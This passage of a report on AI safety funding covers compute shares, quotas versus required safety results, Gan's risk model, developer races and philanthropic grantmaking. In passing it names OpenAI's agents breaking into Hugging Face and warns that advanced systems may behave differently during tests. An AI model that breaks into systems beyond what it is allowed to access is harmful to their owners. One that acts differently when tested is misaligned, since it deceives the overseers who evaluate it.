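The publication figure is weak evidence about developers' budgets. It covers AI research in general, and a paper may cost a few thousand dollars or many millions. It also predates the growth in safety funding since 2023. Still, nothing companies have disclosed suggests that they spend anywhere near a third of their budgets on safety.

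The claim that scale won't solve the problems rests only partly on evidence. Bengio and colleagues accept that larger models are more robust in some respects, but say they are no better or even worse in others. Whether a future model will still need dedicated safety work depends on methods nobody has yet tried on such a model. Bengio and colleagues also admit that technical work may not solve the problems in time, though they think more of it could help because so little has been done.

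Even if all four premises are true, they support spending more on safety but don't show that a third is the right amount. Bengio and colleagues describe a third as comparable to what companies spend on capabilities. That would be true if another third went to neither safety nor capabilities, but if everything else went to capabilities, safety would get half as much as capabilities.

Under the rule of equal marginal value, if returns are logarithmic, each kind of work should get money in proportion to its weight (importance times tractability). A precise case for spending a third on safety research would therefore require showing that it has half the weight of everything else in the R&D budget combined. A company concerned with profits would choose very different weights from a government concerned with its citizens' survival, so the best share depends on whose interests the budget is supposed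 to serve.

With logarithmic returns, the first few percentage points are also the most valuable. Raising the share from 5% to 10% doubles the resources for safety, while raising it from 5% to 33% is about 2.7 doublings. The move to 10% therefore brings more than a third of the benefit with less than a fifth of the added resources. A developer that starts at 1% would gain even more from a modest increase.

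Another obstacle is the field's absorptive capacity, meaning how much new money it can use well within a given time. Anthropic spent $5.93 billion in six months on compute for training, research and internal use. A third of that would be almost $2 billion, which is more than the philanthropic funders planned to spend in all of 2026, and it doesn't include salaries. The company would have to find enough useful experiments, and enough people to design them. OpenAI's 2023 plan was to use an AI system for alignment research, which could turn extra compute into extra research without more staff. But a company that relied on such a system would also have to check that the system's research could be trusted.

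If a company spent a third of the budget on safety, not all of that money would go to reducing catastrophic risk. The research agenda that Bengio and colleagues want to fund includes reducing bias and representing the values of different populations. These may be good uses of money, but a company could reach the target by expanding them without doing more work on loss of control. Their agenda also doesn't list the protection of model weights, which they treat as a security requirement for governments to impose.

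### What companies disclose

No leading developer has published figures that would let an outsider reliably calculate the share of its resources that goes to safety. Anthropic's prospectus contains unusually detailed accounts, but Tom's Hardware's breakdown of them doesn't list safety spending separately. The company runs its chips as one pool for all purposes and doesn't disclose how it decides the split between training, research and serving customers.

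Publication counts are the most systematic evidence. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) sorts safety papers from three leading companies into categories. It includes papers that appear on a company's website or whose first author works for the company. It leaves out unpublished research, which may be a large omission because a company might keep safety research from competitors or not bother to write it up.

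The Future of Life Institute used a broader count in its summer 2026 index, extending a collection by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman. The count includes work that could plausibly help avert large-scale harm from misuse or misalignment. It excludes capability research, papers on hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and model cards (companies' descriptions of a new model and its test results).

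| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January–May 2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 | 46 |
| Google DeepMind | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 | 40 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 | 28 |
| Meta | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |

The institute found no safety papers from xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral. The counts make it very unlikely that all nine companies take published safety research equally seriously, but they don't measure the share of each company's research devoted to safety. OpenAI published less than half as many safety papers as Anthropic in 2025, but if it also did less than half as much research overall, its safety share could have been higher.

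The institute also asked companies how many full-time technical staff worked in their safety research teams. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named teams but gave no numbers. Only the Chinese developer Z.ai gave one, reporting "10+" people in a team that works on immediate product safety. The survey therefore has no staff figure for forward-looking research.

The 1–2% of compute that reportedly went to OpenAI's Superalignment team is the closest thing to a measured safety share at a leading developer. The figure covers only that team, which no longer exists, and comes from a journalistic investigation rather than company accounts. It might understate OpenAI's total at the time, since other teams also worked on safety.

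### Requiring a result instead

Governments could set a limit on risk and let each developer decide how much to spend on meeting it. Bengio and colleagues propose this as well as the one-third share. Under their proposal, each developer would have to prove that its system will stay within the limit by making a safety case, which is a structured argument backed by evidence. Experts employed by the government would check the argument. Aviation and medical device companies already make safety cases.

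Requiring developers to achieve a set level of safety works better than requiring them to spend a fixed share of their budgets on it when some systems are much harder to make safe than others. For example, suppose two developers each have an R&D budget of $5 billion. The first builds a limited system that needs $50 million of safety work, and the second builds a powerful one that needs $900 million. A 10% quota makes each spend $500 million, so the first wastes $450 million and the second is $400 million short. Under a required result, they spend $950 million between them and both systems are safe enough. If the second developer can't find a solution at any price, it can't release its system, whereas a quota would let it go ahead once it had spent the money.

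Requiring a result also rewards efficiency. If a researcher finds a way to get the same safety for half the money, the company can keep the savings, whereas under a quota it would have to spend them on something else that counts as safety.

The main difficulty is that nobody can yet measure safety well enough. Tests can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but they can't reliably rule one out. Bengio and colleagues warn that advanced systems may also behave differently during tests. A company under pressure to release a model might then look for a test it can pass, just as a company under a quota might relabel its spending.

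Companies have also weakened the requirements they set for themselves. Anthropic once committed to pause if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. In 2026 it dropped its commitment to pause regardless of what competitors did, arguing that the risk depends on the actions of several developers. OpenAI says it may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The Future of Life Institute found no public plan from either company that puts a numerical limit on the risk of losing control. A requirement that a company can redefine under competitive pressure is no firmer than a promise to set aside compute for safety, so this approach needs a government or other outside body to set and enforce the limits.

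An advantage of quotas is that spending is easier to observe than safety. Gan cites research showing that outsiders can detect and count compute, and that cloud providers can tell whether customers are training models or running them. It is much harder to tell safety research from capability research, especially since good safety research can also make a model more capable.

The same overlap affects how much a regulator loses by committing to a constant safety share before knowing how well safety research works. Gan finds that the loss is small across the cases he tests, as long as safety research doesn't also advance capabilities. If it does, the quota may speed up the technology it was meant to make safer.

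A quota can also protect research that a company doesn't need to meet current requirements. Research on supervising systems smarter than people may take years and not help with this year's release, so a company that only has to meet a limit for its next model has little reason to fund it. OpenAI's Superalignment team was doing this kind of research when the company repeatedly prioritized other uses of its chips.

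But a fixed share of fast-growing compute can grow faster than a team's ability to use it. In Gan's model, a 5% share provides twice as much compute after six months. If a team's headcount grows by half in a year while its compute quadruples, each researcher has almost three times as much to use. It would make sense to let a team hand back chips it can't use, provided the team decides this and not the managers who want the chips.

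### Moving resources after an incident

The incidents of summer 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, show why some people want safety spending to respond to events. A quota set in January would not have changed after the break-in. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports that Anthropic said in its prospectus that it had delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns. If a training run can't start until security is good enough, the company has a strong reason to move its best engineers to security.

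During a delay to a training run, giving compute to safety research also takes less away from other work than usual. Developers can't save unused computing time for later, so chips reserved for the delayed run would sit idle unless someone else used them. They won't necessarily go to safety researchers, since customers or another training run could take them.

Even a dramatic response to an incident can leave a developer's annual safety share almost unchanged. Anthropic's compute for training, research and internal use cost about $230 million a week in the first half of 2026. If a hypothetical delay freed a tenth of that for four weeks and safety teams got half of it, they would gain about $46 million, or 0.8% of the half-year total. In a second hypothetical case, moving 100 of a company's 2,000 technical staff to safety for two months would raise the year's staff share by 0.8 percentage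 points.

Redirecting a small number of staff may still do a lot of good at the right moment. Engineers can repair a faulty barrier around a test environment within weeks, and a hundred of them may do so faster than ten. Research is harder to speed up, because people who join a safety project for two months may spend much of that time learning the subject, and the knowledge needed to prevent an incident has to exist before it happens. Supporters of quotas can fairly argue that a company that moves staff only after a failure has been spending too little on prevention.

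The two approaches suit different work, so a regulator could use both. It could set required results for security, evaluations and the behaviour of each new model, and let the developer decide how much to spend on meeting them. It could set a minimum share only for forward-looking research. For the hypothetical developer with $6 billion of R&D compute, a 5% minimum would be $300 million, two and a half times what it now spends on such research. Because instruction training and release tests wouldn't count, the company couldn't reach the minimum by relabelling them. It might still describe some capability research as safety research, so independent experts would have to review the projects as well as the accounts.

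## Taking safety compute from customers or from capability research

A developer that reserves more compute for safety research has to take it from serving customers or from capability research. Taking it from customers reduces the services they get and the company's revenue, while taking it from capability research delays better models.

Capability research consists mostly of experiments. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024 and that about 10% of it went to the final training runs of models it released. The rest paid for testing ideas, generating synthetic training data and basic research. A developer could therefore cut its research compute substantially and still finish the model it is training now, but it would have fewer tested ideas for later models.

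### Minimum shares for customers and safety

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, proposed in *How to pace the US frontier* that the US government require each leading developer to spend at least 70% of its compute on outside customers and at least 25% on safety research. That would leave at most 5% for capability research. Unlike OpenAI's 20% pledge, these shares would apply to all of a company's compute as it grows.

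Regulators would struggle to tell safety research from capability research, so the proposal would make companies publish the code and results of everything they run on the safety share. A company that used that share for capability research would pay the full cost, while its competitors would also benefit. But researchers may avoid testing the company's newest methods if they have to publish them, which would make their work less relevant. The AI Futures Project would therefore start with a minimum safety share of about 5%, allow auditors to approve exceptions, and raise the minimum once the rules seemed to work.

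The customer share has a loophole too. A company could sell compute to an outside firm, which would use it to generate training data and sell that data to the company. The proposal would ban developers from buying AI-generated data and from training on customers' data. Auditors inside each company would check compliance.

These minimums would be a drastic change for Anthropic, which spent at most 27% of its compute bill on paying customers in the first half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. IFP's *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* argues for a conditional rule instead. Regulators would first specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks, and would push a company to move resources to customers or safety only after it crossed a threshold.

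### How Gan's model works

Gan builds his model to work out whether extra safety compute should come from customers or from capability research, which neither proposal settles. The model covers the period from when AI can fully automate coding to when it outperforms top experts at almost every intellectual task. At full speed this takes 18 months, during which the developer's compute doubles every six months. Capability research gets 50% of the compute, safety research 5% and customers 45%.

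The speed of progress depends on the square root of the compute that capability research uses:

speed = φ × √(research share × total compute)

Here φ is research productivity, which rises tenfold over the period as better models help build their successors. Halving the research share cuts the speed to 71% of what it was. This delays the end of the period by only 4.1 months, because the slower developer does its later research with more chips.

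The same formula gives a rough estimate of the effect of the AI Futures Project's minimums. With 5% of compute instead of 50%, capability research would take about 33 months instead of 18. The AI Futures Project assumes that the published safety research would advance capabilities as much as another 5% of compute, which would shorten the 33 months to about 28. That is still ten months longer than with 50% of compute, and close to the longest delay the group thinks the United States can risk, since it estimates that China would catch up in about a year if American progress stopped.

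The central equation gives the risk of catastrophe at each moment, which Gan defines as a permanent loss of human control over AI:

risk per month = (h + k × speed) × e^(−S)

- h is the risk from each month spent at a given level of capability, because a model in use has repeated chances to cause harm.
- k is the risk from each step of progress, because training a more capable model is dangerous however long it takes.
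- S is the stock of safety knowledge. Each addition of about 0.7 halves all later risk.

Slower research adds months of exposure to risk but also gives safety knowledge more time to build up. Suppose one stage of progress takes three months, with a 1% risk in each month and a 3% risk from the progress itself, for a total of about 6%. If the developer takes four months instead, the total rises to about 7%. But if safety knowledge gained through the slower pace has reduced every risk by a fifth, the total falls to about 5.6%.

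Slowing down therefore helps only if safety research is productive enough. In the model, half of safety learning needs no dedicated compute, since the developer learns from watching its models in use. The other half grows with the square root of the share of compute spent on safety, so raising that share from 5% to 10% speeds up safety learning overall by about a fifth. If safety research were less than about 16% as productive as Gan assumes, the risk from longer exposure would outweigh the benefit of the extra knowledge.

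### Which source costs less

Gan compares taking compute from customers with taking it from capability research by how much service customers lose for each reduction in risk. In his main case, customers may lose 11.5% of the value they would have received over the 18 months, or about two months' worth. If the developer takes the compute from customers at a constant rate, customers' share falls from 45% to 35.2% and safety's rises to 14.8%, while capability research continues at full speed.

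He then compares taking the next chip for safety from customers with taking it from capability research. Taking it from capability research removes 25% more risk, because knowledge has longer to accumulate. But it also makes customers wait for better models and for the chips that capability research will release when the period ends. The harm from the wait for chips depends on how many of them customers could use.

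| Share of compute customers can use afterwards | Risk removed per unit of service lost, taking from customers | Risk removed per unit of service lost, taking from research | Cheaper source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% (all the released chips) | 0.084 | 0.062 | Customers |
| 63.5% | 0.084 | 0.084 | Equal |
| 45% (none of them) | 0.084 | 0.111 | Capability research |

Customers should give up more compute now if they could use more later, because they gain more from finishing on time. A delay would hurt them more than losing some chips today.

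The threshold rises as customers give up more compute, because each further chip is a greater loss when they have less left. Once they give up more than about 30% of the value of their services, capability research becomes the source with the smaller loss, even if customers could use every chip it releases.

### Why safety spending should come early

At the 11.5% budget, the timing of safety spending matters more than its source. The rules in the table all take the same amount of extra compute from customers and leave research at 50%.

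| Rule | Safety share | Modelled chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 5% | 75% |
| Constant share | 14.8% | 57.7% |
| One change, 30% of the way through | 25.8%, then 5% | 52.1% |
| Up to eleven changes | Over a third at first, falling to 5% by halfway | 51.0% |

Knowledge gained early reduces more of the later risks. Taking compute from customers early also sacrifices less, because the developer has fewer chips and weaker models to offer them. One well-timed change provides most of the benefit, so a regulator wouldn't need a complicated schedule. Allowing cuts to capability research as well improves on the 51% by less than one percentage point.

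If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the same approach lowers it to 14%. In both cases it roughly halves the risk that accumulates over the period.

The AI Futures Project puts more weight on the late stages because it thinks a slowdown is most valuable when the dangers are greatest and AI systems are good enough to help with alignment research. This is partly a different question, since it concerns when to slow capability research, but it also challenges one of Gan's assumptions. In his baseline, better models make capability research ten times as productive and safety research no more productive. He calculates that the case for spending early can reverse only if safety research becomes more than about three times as productive over the period. Safety research would exceed that threshold if AI helped it as much as capability research.

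### What Anthropic's accounts show

The 63.5% threshold applies when capability research takes half of all compute. If it takes more, moving one percentage point to safety slows progress by less. Gan finds that when capability research's current share is above 64%, taking compute from it sacrifices less than taking compute from customers, regardless of what customers could use later. He applies this test to Anthropic's prospectus, in which at least 73% of compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers, and concludes that extra safety compute should come from capability research.

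Tom's Hardware's breakdown of the filing confirms the 73%, but that share also covers free users, internal use and safety research. Free access cost at most an estimated $640 million, and subtracting that full amount leaves 66%. Gan also cites Anthropic's estimate that safety used about 6% of the company's research compute in one week of 2026. That estimate relies on best-effort labels and covers only a week, but it is a more direct measure than the reported figure for OpenAI's Superalignment team. Subtracting 6% of the remainder for safety leaves between 62% and 69% of all compute, depending on the actual cost of free access. Any internal use unrelated to research would lower both figures.

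The accounts therefore make the claim plausible but don't establish it, and the answer could differ between companies and years. Gan cites an estimate that research and development took about half of OpenAI's compute spending in 2025. On that estimate, taking compute from customers would sacrifice less than taking it from research if customers could use the chips released later.

The test also depends on how quickly extra compute loses value to customers. Gan assumes that the value of their services rises with the square root of the compute and model quality they get. Safety compute should come from capability research, even at his baseline shares, if that value rises only with the fourth root, and from customers if it rises almost in proportion. Data on how buyers respond to prices support taking it from capability research, but they cover only short-run responses.

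Gan also makes an argument that relies less on the model. Anthropic cannot meet customer demand, yet it keeps most of its compute for other uses, so it seems to value a chip in research above the revenue the chip would earn. A regulator who also counted the risk of catastrophe would value that research less than the company does, and would cut it before rationing customers further.

### How far to trust the numbers

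Gan's paper is a preprint by a single economist. He used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra, write the simulation code and edit the draft, and says he checked all the output. Readers can reproduce simple results, such as the 4.1-month delay, from the formulas. Gan reports that independent numerical methods agree with his main calculations, but these checks don't test his assumptions.

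The risk figures are judgements from a scenario. The AI Futures Project offered the 18 months and the 75% "for the sake of example" and said it was highly uncertain. It also guessed that strict limits on risk could lower the risk from 75% to around 40%. Gan treats the 40% as the result of a 12-month pause at the start, which the original proposal doesn't describe, and uses it to estimate how productive safety research is. The results depend heavily on that estimate. If safety research were a quarter as productive, the chance of catastrophe at full speed would be 98%, and nearly tripling the safety share would lower it only to 97%.

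The model also assumes that the danger ends after the 18 months. If the danger instead continues at the same level and fades only as safety knowledge grows, nearly tripling the safety share still leaves a 99% chance of catastrophe. The finding that safety work reduces risk for longer when it is done earlier is more believable than any of the percentages.

### When developers race

Gan's main model has one developer and represents rivals only by a limit on delay. Real developers choose their safety spending partly in response to one another. Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that an early model of a race between developers, published by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman in 2016, showed that the value of arriving first can weaken incentives for safety.

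In a hypothetical example, two equally capable developers compete for a $100 billion market that only the winner gets. Each spends either 15% or 5% of its compute on safety. The winner's model has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if the winner spent 15%, and a 20% chance if it spent 5%. If there is a catastrophe, neither developer earns anything. Each has a 50% chance of winning if they spend the same share on safety, but a developer that spends less than its rival has a 65% chance. The table gives one developer's expected earnings.

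| | Rival spends 15% | Rival spends 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Developer spends 15% | $45bn | $31.5bn |
| Developer spends 5% | $52bn | $40bn |

Whatever its rival does, each developer expects to earn more by spending 5% on safety than by spending 15%. Both therefore spend 5% and expect $40 billion each, although they would expect $45 billion each if both spent 15%. The chance of catastrophe is also twice as high as it would be if both spent 15%, and the dollar figures exclude the harm to everyone else.

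*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. In their model, splitting the same total resources among more firms shifts the firms toward speed and makes a catastrophe more likely if AGI arrives. Above a critical market size, firms keep racing even though achieving AGI has negative expected value for them. This can make sense for each firm, because dropping out doesn't protect it from a catastrophe that a rival causes. Mergers, limits on resources, binding commitments and a cautious public competitor can all help in some circumstances, as could a tax that makes firms pay for the risk they create.

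Firms don't always race, however. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-seeking firms that choose how fast to develop AI while safety research gradually raises the level of capability that is safe. When neither firm is ahead, both can pause if they are only slightly above the safe level, but they race if they are far above it. Restraint is easier if the firms care about harm to society, and harder if they can hide how capable their systems are. An agreement therefore has a better chance before capabilities far exceed the safe level.

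### What one developer should do

According to thezvi, Anthropic's prospectus indicates that the company won't slow frontier AI development on its own and would lose to its rivals if it failed to automate AI research. Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models two rival countries, gives this position some support. In the model, a ceiling on risk lowers the leader's own chance of causing a catastrophe from 75% to 65%, but it raises the global chance from 80% to 97% if the follower keeps racing.

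This is a reason against one developer slowing down a lot on its own, but a much weaker reason against a small cut to capability research. In Gan's main model, moving five percentage points from capability research to safety doubles the safety share and delays the end of the period by about 18 days. A developer with a lead of several months could accept that delay without losing its lead, while one whose rivals are only weeks behind would have a better reason not to make the cut.

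A developer can also take the compute from customers, which doesn't slow its research directly. Anthropic earned almost $7 for every dollar of compute it used to serve paying customers in the first half of 2026, so moving 5% of its total compute away from them could have cost about $3 billion in revenue over six months. The loss would be smaller if Anthropic gave up its least valuable business first or raised prices. Losing revenue might also leave it able to buy fewer chips later, which Gan's model doesn't include.

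Competition gives each developer a stronger reason to seek an agreement. In the invented race, suppose each developer promises to spend 15% as long as the other does, and each can quickly detect a breach. If one cuts to 5%, its rival does the same, so it expects $40 billion instead of $52 billion and does better by keeping its promise. A developer that says it can't act alone should therefore be willing to make this conditional promise and let outsiders check its compute. According to thezvi, Anthropic has accepted outside evaluators inside the company without waiting for others, but wants the rest of any slowdown to apply across the industry.

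## Choosing recipients and coordinating funders

Developers pay for their own safety teams, so philanthropic funders mostly choose among nonprofits, universities, individuals and young companies. Each funder's choice also depends on what other funders do, because a gift to a group may change how much others give it.

### Five kinds of recipient

A developer's own safety team can study models before release and change how the company trains them. No outsider has comparable access. But the company controls the team's compute, as OpenAI's Superalignment researchers found, and can decide what the team publishes.

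Independent nonprofits are freer to criticise AI developers, but the developers decide how much these nonprofits see. *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) reports that OpenAI called in Redwood Research, which Coefficient Giving helped to start and still funds, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Redwood needed OpenAI's invitation to use the expertise that donors had funded.

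Academics can publish results that no company would like, and they also train students. They tend to work more slowly than developers, and their funders can be slow too. Schmidt Sciences, the science foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, closed two calls for AI safety proposals in May 2026, with decisions due that summer. Manifund had found no announced awards by 1 November.

Individuals can start within days and cost little, but they often work unsupervised. Companies can raise private capital on top of a grant. Theorem, which builds tools for proving that AI-written code is correct, began as a research nonprofit with Coefficient Giving's support and now has commercial investors. But a company may drop safety work that its customers won't buy.

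| Recipient | Access to unreleased models | Independence from developers | Speed | Who can hold it to account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own team | Best | Lowest | Fast, if the company supplies compute | Managers and shareholders |
| Independent nonprofit | By invitation | High, unless developers fund it | Fast once it has staff | Its board and funders |
| University | Usually little | High, unless developers fund it | Slow | Other academics and the university |
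| Individual | Usually none | Varies | Fastest to start | Often only the funder |
| Company | By contract | Lower if developers are its customers | Fast | Investors and customers |

Access and independence tend to conflict, so the best recipient depends on the project. A new training method is most useful to people who train large models, but a test that might delay a release should come from people whose salaries don't depend on the release.

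### One large grant or thousands of small ones

Coefficient granted Resolution $160 million to try to give a nonprofit some of an AI developer's advantages. Resolution wants a large group of researchers working closely together, with enough compute to have AI systems help with mathematical theory and to run experiments short of large training runs. It will pay well above nonprofit and academic salaries, though it won't match the equity that developers offer. Coefficient confirmed the grant six weeks after their first conversation.

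The case for such a large early bet is that a small team may never reach the scale at which this kind of research works, in which case forty groups with $4 million each could achieve less than one group with $160 million. But if small teams can do the research, forty groups would try more ideas. If each had an independent 2% chance of an important result, the chance that at least one succeeds would be 55%, and the single large group would need better odds than that to be the better bet.

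Nobody knows either probability. Even the unconditional part of the grant, $108 million, is more than the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its 2026 main round. Failure could also be informative, since Resolution aims, among other things, to find out why alignment is hard, if it is.

BlueDot Impact makes much smaller grants. Manifund reports that by 1 November 2026 it had made 1,181 "rapid grants" averaging about $3,000 and 95 career grants averaging about $59,000. Decisions took an average of five days for rapid grants and 12 for career grants. Because the grants are small, most can fail without much loss. If one rapid grant in 340 leads to work worth $1 million, the programme produces about as much value as it gives out in rapid grants.

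Small grants also reach people whom a large funder would never meet, and they let funders see who does good work before committing more money. Demand for them seems high. In a $1 million round run by grantmaking.ai, a platform housed at Manifund, reviewers endorsed 91 of 581 applications, and the money paid for 33 projects.

But small grants can't replace large ones. BlueDot's average across both programmes is about $7,200, so spending $160 million at that rate would take some 22,000 grants. At two hours each, those would take one person about 25 years. A few dozen staff could manage the work, but they would be unlikely to find that many good applicants, and each grant would be too small to buy a cluster of chips. A large funder can instead give to a regranter such as BlueDot, as Coefficient has, and save its own staff time for large grants.

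### When one gift replaces another

Crowding out happens when one funder's gift causes another funder to give less to the same recipient. Suppose a group needs $10 million and funder A would cover it all. If funder B gives $4 million, A gives only $6 million. The group has the same budget as before, and A has $4 million left for its next-best grant, which B has in effect funded.

Suppose funder B gives $4 million to a group that funder A would otherwise have given the same amount. The group does 10 units of good per $1 million, but B's gift frees A's money for A's next-best grant, which does 6 units per $1 million. B's gift therefore adds 24 units of good, not 40. B would have added 32 units by funding a different project that does 8 units per $1 million and that A would never have funded.

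Crowding out can also be partial. If A withdraws a fraction c of each dollar that B gives, the good done by B's dollar is

(1 − c) × v + c × a

where v is the value of a dollar to the group and a is its value in A's next-best grant. If A withdraws half, B's dollar is worth 8 in the example. To estimate c, B has to ask what A would otherwise have done, and A may not want to say.

This matters in AI safety because Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, already fully funds many groups. According to *SFF is very suboptimal*, a 2026 post by one of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grant evaluators, Good Ventures is often happy for flexible donors to skip those groups and support good projects it won't fund. The post criticizes the fund's evaluators for paying too little attention to this.

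Funders who know about crowding out may delay a grant in the hope that someone else will pay. Suppose a project is worth 100 units to each of two funders, and either could pay for all of it by giving up another grant that is worth 60 units to her and nothing to the other funder. Paying now gains her 40 units. If she waits three months and the other funder pays, she gains 100. If the other doesn't pay, she can still fund the project, but the delay reduces its value by 20 units, so she gains only 20. Waiting is better for her if she thinks the other is more than 25% likely to pay. Both funders may think so, in which case the project is needlessly delayed.

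The game arises only because each funder ignores what the other has to give up. Funders with the same aims wouldn't care who paid, and funders with different aims can agree to share the cost. If each pays half and gives up 30 units elsewhere, each gains 70 and the project starts on time.

Lightcone Commons, a platform through which donors make grants together, splits costs in proportion to how much each donor is giving away. Suppose one donor has $3 million to give and wants a project to get up to $100,000, while another has $1 million and wants it to get up to $150,000. They share the first $100,000 three to one, and the second donor pays the last $50,000 alone, so each pays $75,000. Nobody can pay a smaller share by committing last, although a donor can still leave a project off her list and hope that others fund it.

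### Matching

A match is a promise to give more if others give. It is the opposite of crowding out, but only if the matching money would otherwise go elsewhere. If the funder would have given it to the same group anyway, the match affects only how other donors feel.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund began offering matching pledges in 2025. About $9.7 million of the $34.3 million it recommended that year depended on outside donations, according to its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, could get about $1.6 million, of which $1.4 million was a matching pledge. Applicants who accepted a match got a higher score because the match might bring in extra money. That gives them a reason to accept even if they doubt they can raise the outside donations.

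Whether a conditional pledge is paid may also depend on fewer donors than it seems to. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, offered Lightcone Commons $10 million for its first round if others gave $10 million. The tentative list of other donors already came to about $14.3 million, so another $1 million from a new donor would not have brought in any more of Tallinn's money. Only Moskovitz, with about $5 million, was giving enough that his withdrawal alone would have left the total below $10 million.

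### Whether outside donors can do two to five times as much good

Coefficient's 2025 claim that it can usually offer outside donors grants two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grant rests on four reasons:

1. Good Ventures declines some excellent grants that Coefficient would like it to make.
2. Some groups need a wider mix of funders for their credibility or independence.
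3. Coefficient and Good Ventures have blind spots that others could correct.
4. The field as a whole has too little money. Coefficient Giving estimates that climate philanthropy received about 20 times as much.

Only the first two support the multiple. If the whole field is short of money, Good Ventures' marginal grant is also very valuable, so the multiple needn't be high. Coefficient can't recommend grants it has failed to notice, so its blind spots are a reason to fund independent judgement, such as the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which was already supporting technical work before Coefficient scaled up its own.

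The second reason can produce a large multiple from a modest advantage when each outside dollar lets a group accept another from Good Ventures. If Good Ventures' marginal dollar is worth 1 and a dollar to the group is worth v, the outside dollar does

2v − 1

units of good, because it directs two dollars to the group and takes one from Good Ventures' next-best grant. A group that uses money 1.5 times as well gives the outside donor a multiple of 2, and one that uses it three times as well gives a multiple of 5. If the group is no better than Good Ventures' marginal grant, the match adds nothing.

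Coefficient's article gives no list of grants or calculation to support its range. Coefficient also gains influence when more donors take its advice, and it was already advising more than 20 on AI safety. Its staff are well placed to know of grants they would like to see and Good Ventures won't make, so the estimate is good evidence that they know of some, but poor evidence that the right multiple is 5 rather than 1.5. A donor could test the claim by asking Coefficient for some of the grants it recommends and some of Good Ventures' marginal ones, removing the labels, and having an independent grantmaker rate them all.

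The range may also be out of date. Coefficient's AI commitments have nearly tripled since 2025, which should have lowered the value of Good Ventures' marginal grant and raised the multiple. But new donors may have lowered the multiple by taking the best neglected grants.

### How the S-process works

The Survival and Flourishing Fund lets funders delegate to several evaluators without giving any of them a fixed budget. The "S" stands for simulation. Andrew Critch, Tallinn and Oliver Habryka developed the method, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF’s “S-process” for making grant recommendations*. It has five steps:

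1. Evaluators, whom the fund calls recommenders, read applications and draw a marginal value curve for each one. In the simplest version they enter the value of the first dollar and the amount beyond which more money is useless.
2. They discuss the applications and revise their curves.
3. Each funder draws similar curves for the evaluators, showing how much she values letting each of them direct her next dollar.
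4. An algorithm allocates the budget in small sums. Each sum goes to the evaluator whom the funder values most at that point, and then to the applicant whom that evaluator values most, given what every applicant has already received.
5. The funder adjusts the result and makes the final decision.

Suppose a funder has $600,000 and two evaluators, Ana and Ben, who are considering a research lab, a training course and a think tank. All the curves are straight lines. The funder's curve for Ana starts at 10 and reaches zero at $500,000, and the funder's curve for Ben starts at 7 and reaches zero at $350,000.

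| | Research lab | Training course | Think tank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10, zero at $500,000 | 7, zero at $350,000 | 0 |
| Ben | 9, zero at $300,000 | 2, zero at $100,000 | 7, zero at $350,000 |

The algorithm allocates the money in sums of $100,000.

| Sum | Funder's value for Ana and Ben | Who directs it | That evaluator's top two values | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 and 7 | Ana | Lab 10, course 7 | Lab |
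| 2 | 8 and 7 | Ana | Lab 8, course 7 | Lab |
| 3 | 6 and 7 | Ben | Think tank 7, lab 3 | Think tank |
| 4 | 6 and 5 | Ana | Course 7, lab 6 | Course |
| 5 | 4 and 5 | Ben | Think tank 5, lab 3 | Think tank |
| 6 | 4 and 3 | Ana | Lab 6, course 5 | Lab |

The lab gets $300,000, the think tank $200,000 and the course $100,000. The process limits duplication. Ben rated the lab highest, but Ana had already funded it by his turn, so his money went to his second choice.

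It doesn't fully prevent waiting games. If Ana pretends that the lab's value starts at 6 and reaches zero at $300,000, Ben directs one of his sums to the lab. The lab then gets $200,000, the course $300,000 and the think tank only $100,000. Measured by Ana's true values, the total rises from 31 to 33. Evaluators can read each other's notes, which makes such misreporting riskier.

The think tank gets a third of the money although Ana thinks it is worthless. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H2-process recommendations announcement* describes how the process favours projects that at least one evaluator is excited about over projects that everyone finds acceptable. This helps unusual ideas get funded, but also harmful ones. If each of twelve evaluators has an independent 5% chance of being mistakenly excited about a harmful project, there is a 46% chance that at least one of them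 will be.

The fund offsets this slightly with an artificial evaluator that averages everyone's curves, which favours projects with broad support. In 2025 it also used the curves to publish further recommendations beyond Tallinn's budget, so that other donors could see which groups still needed money (Survival and Flourishing Fund, *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round*, 2025).

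### The 2026 round

The 2026 main round recommended $63.1 million across 115 grants, more than twice the top of the organisers' estimate of $14–28 million. It had two funders, Tallinn with $34.1 million and Moskovitz with $29.0 million. The 2021 round had three funders, although Manifund calls the 2026 round the fund's first with more than one.

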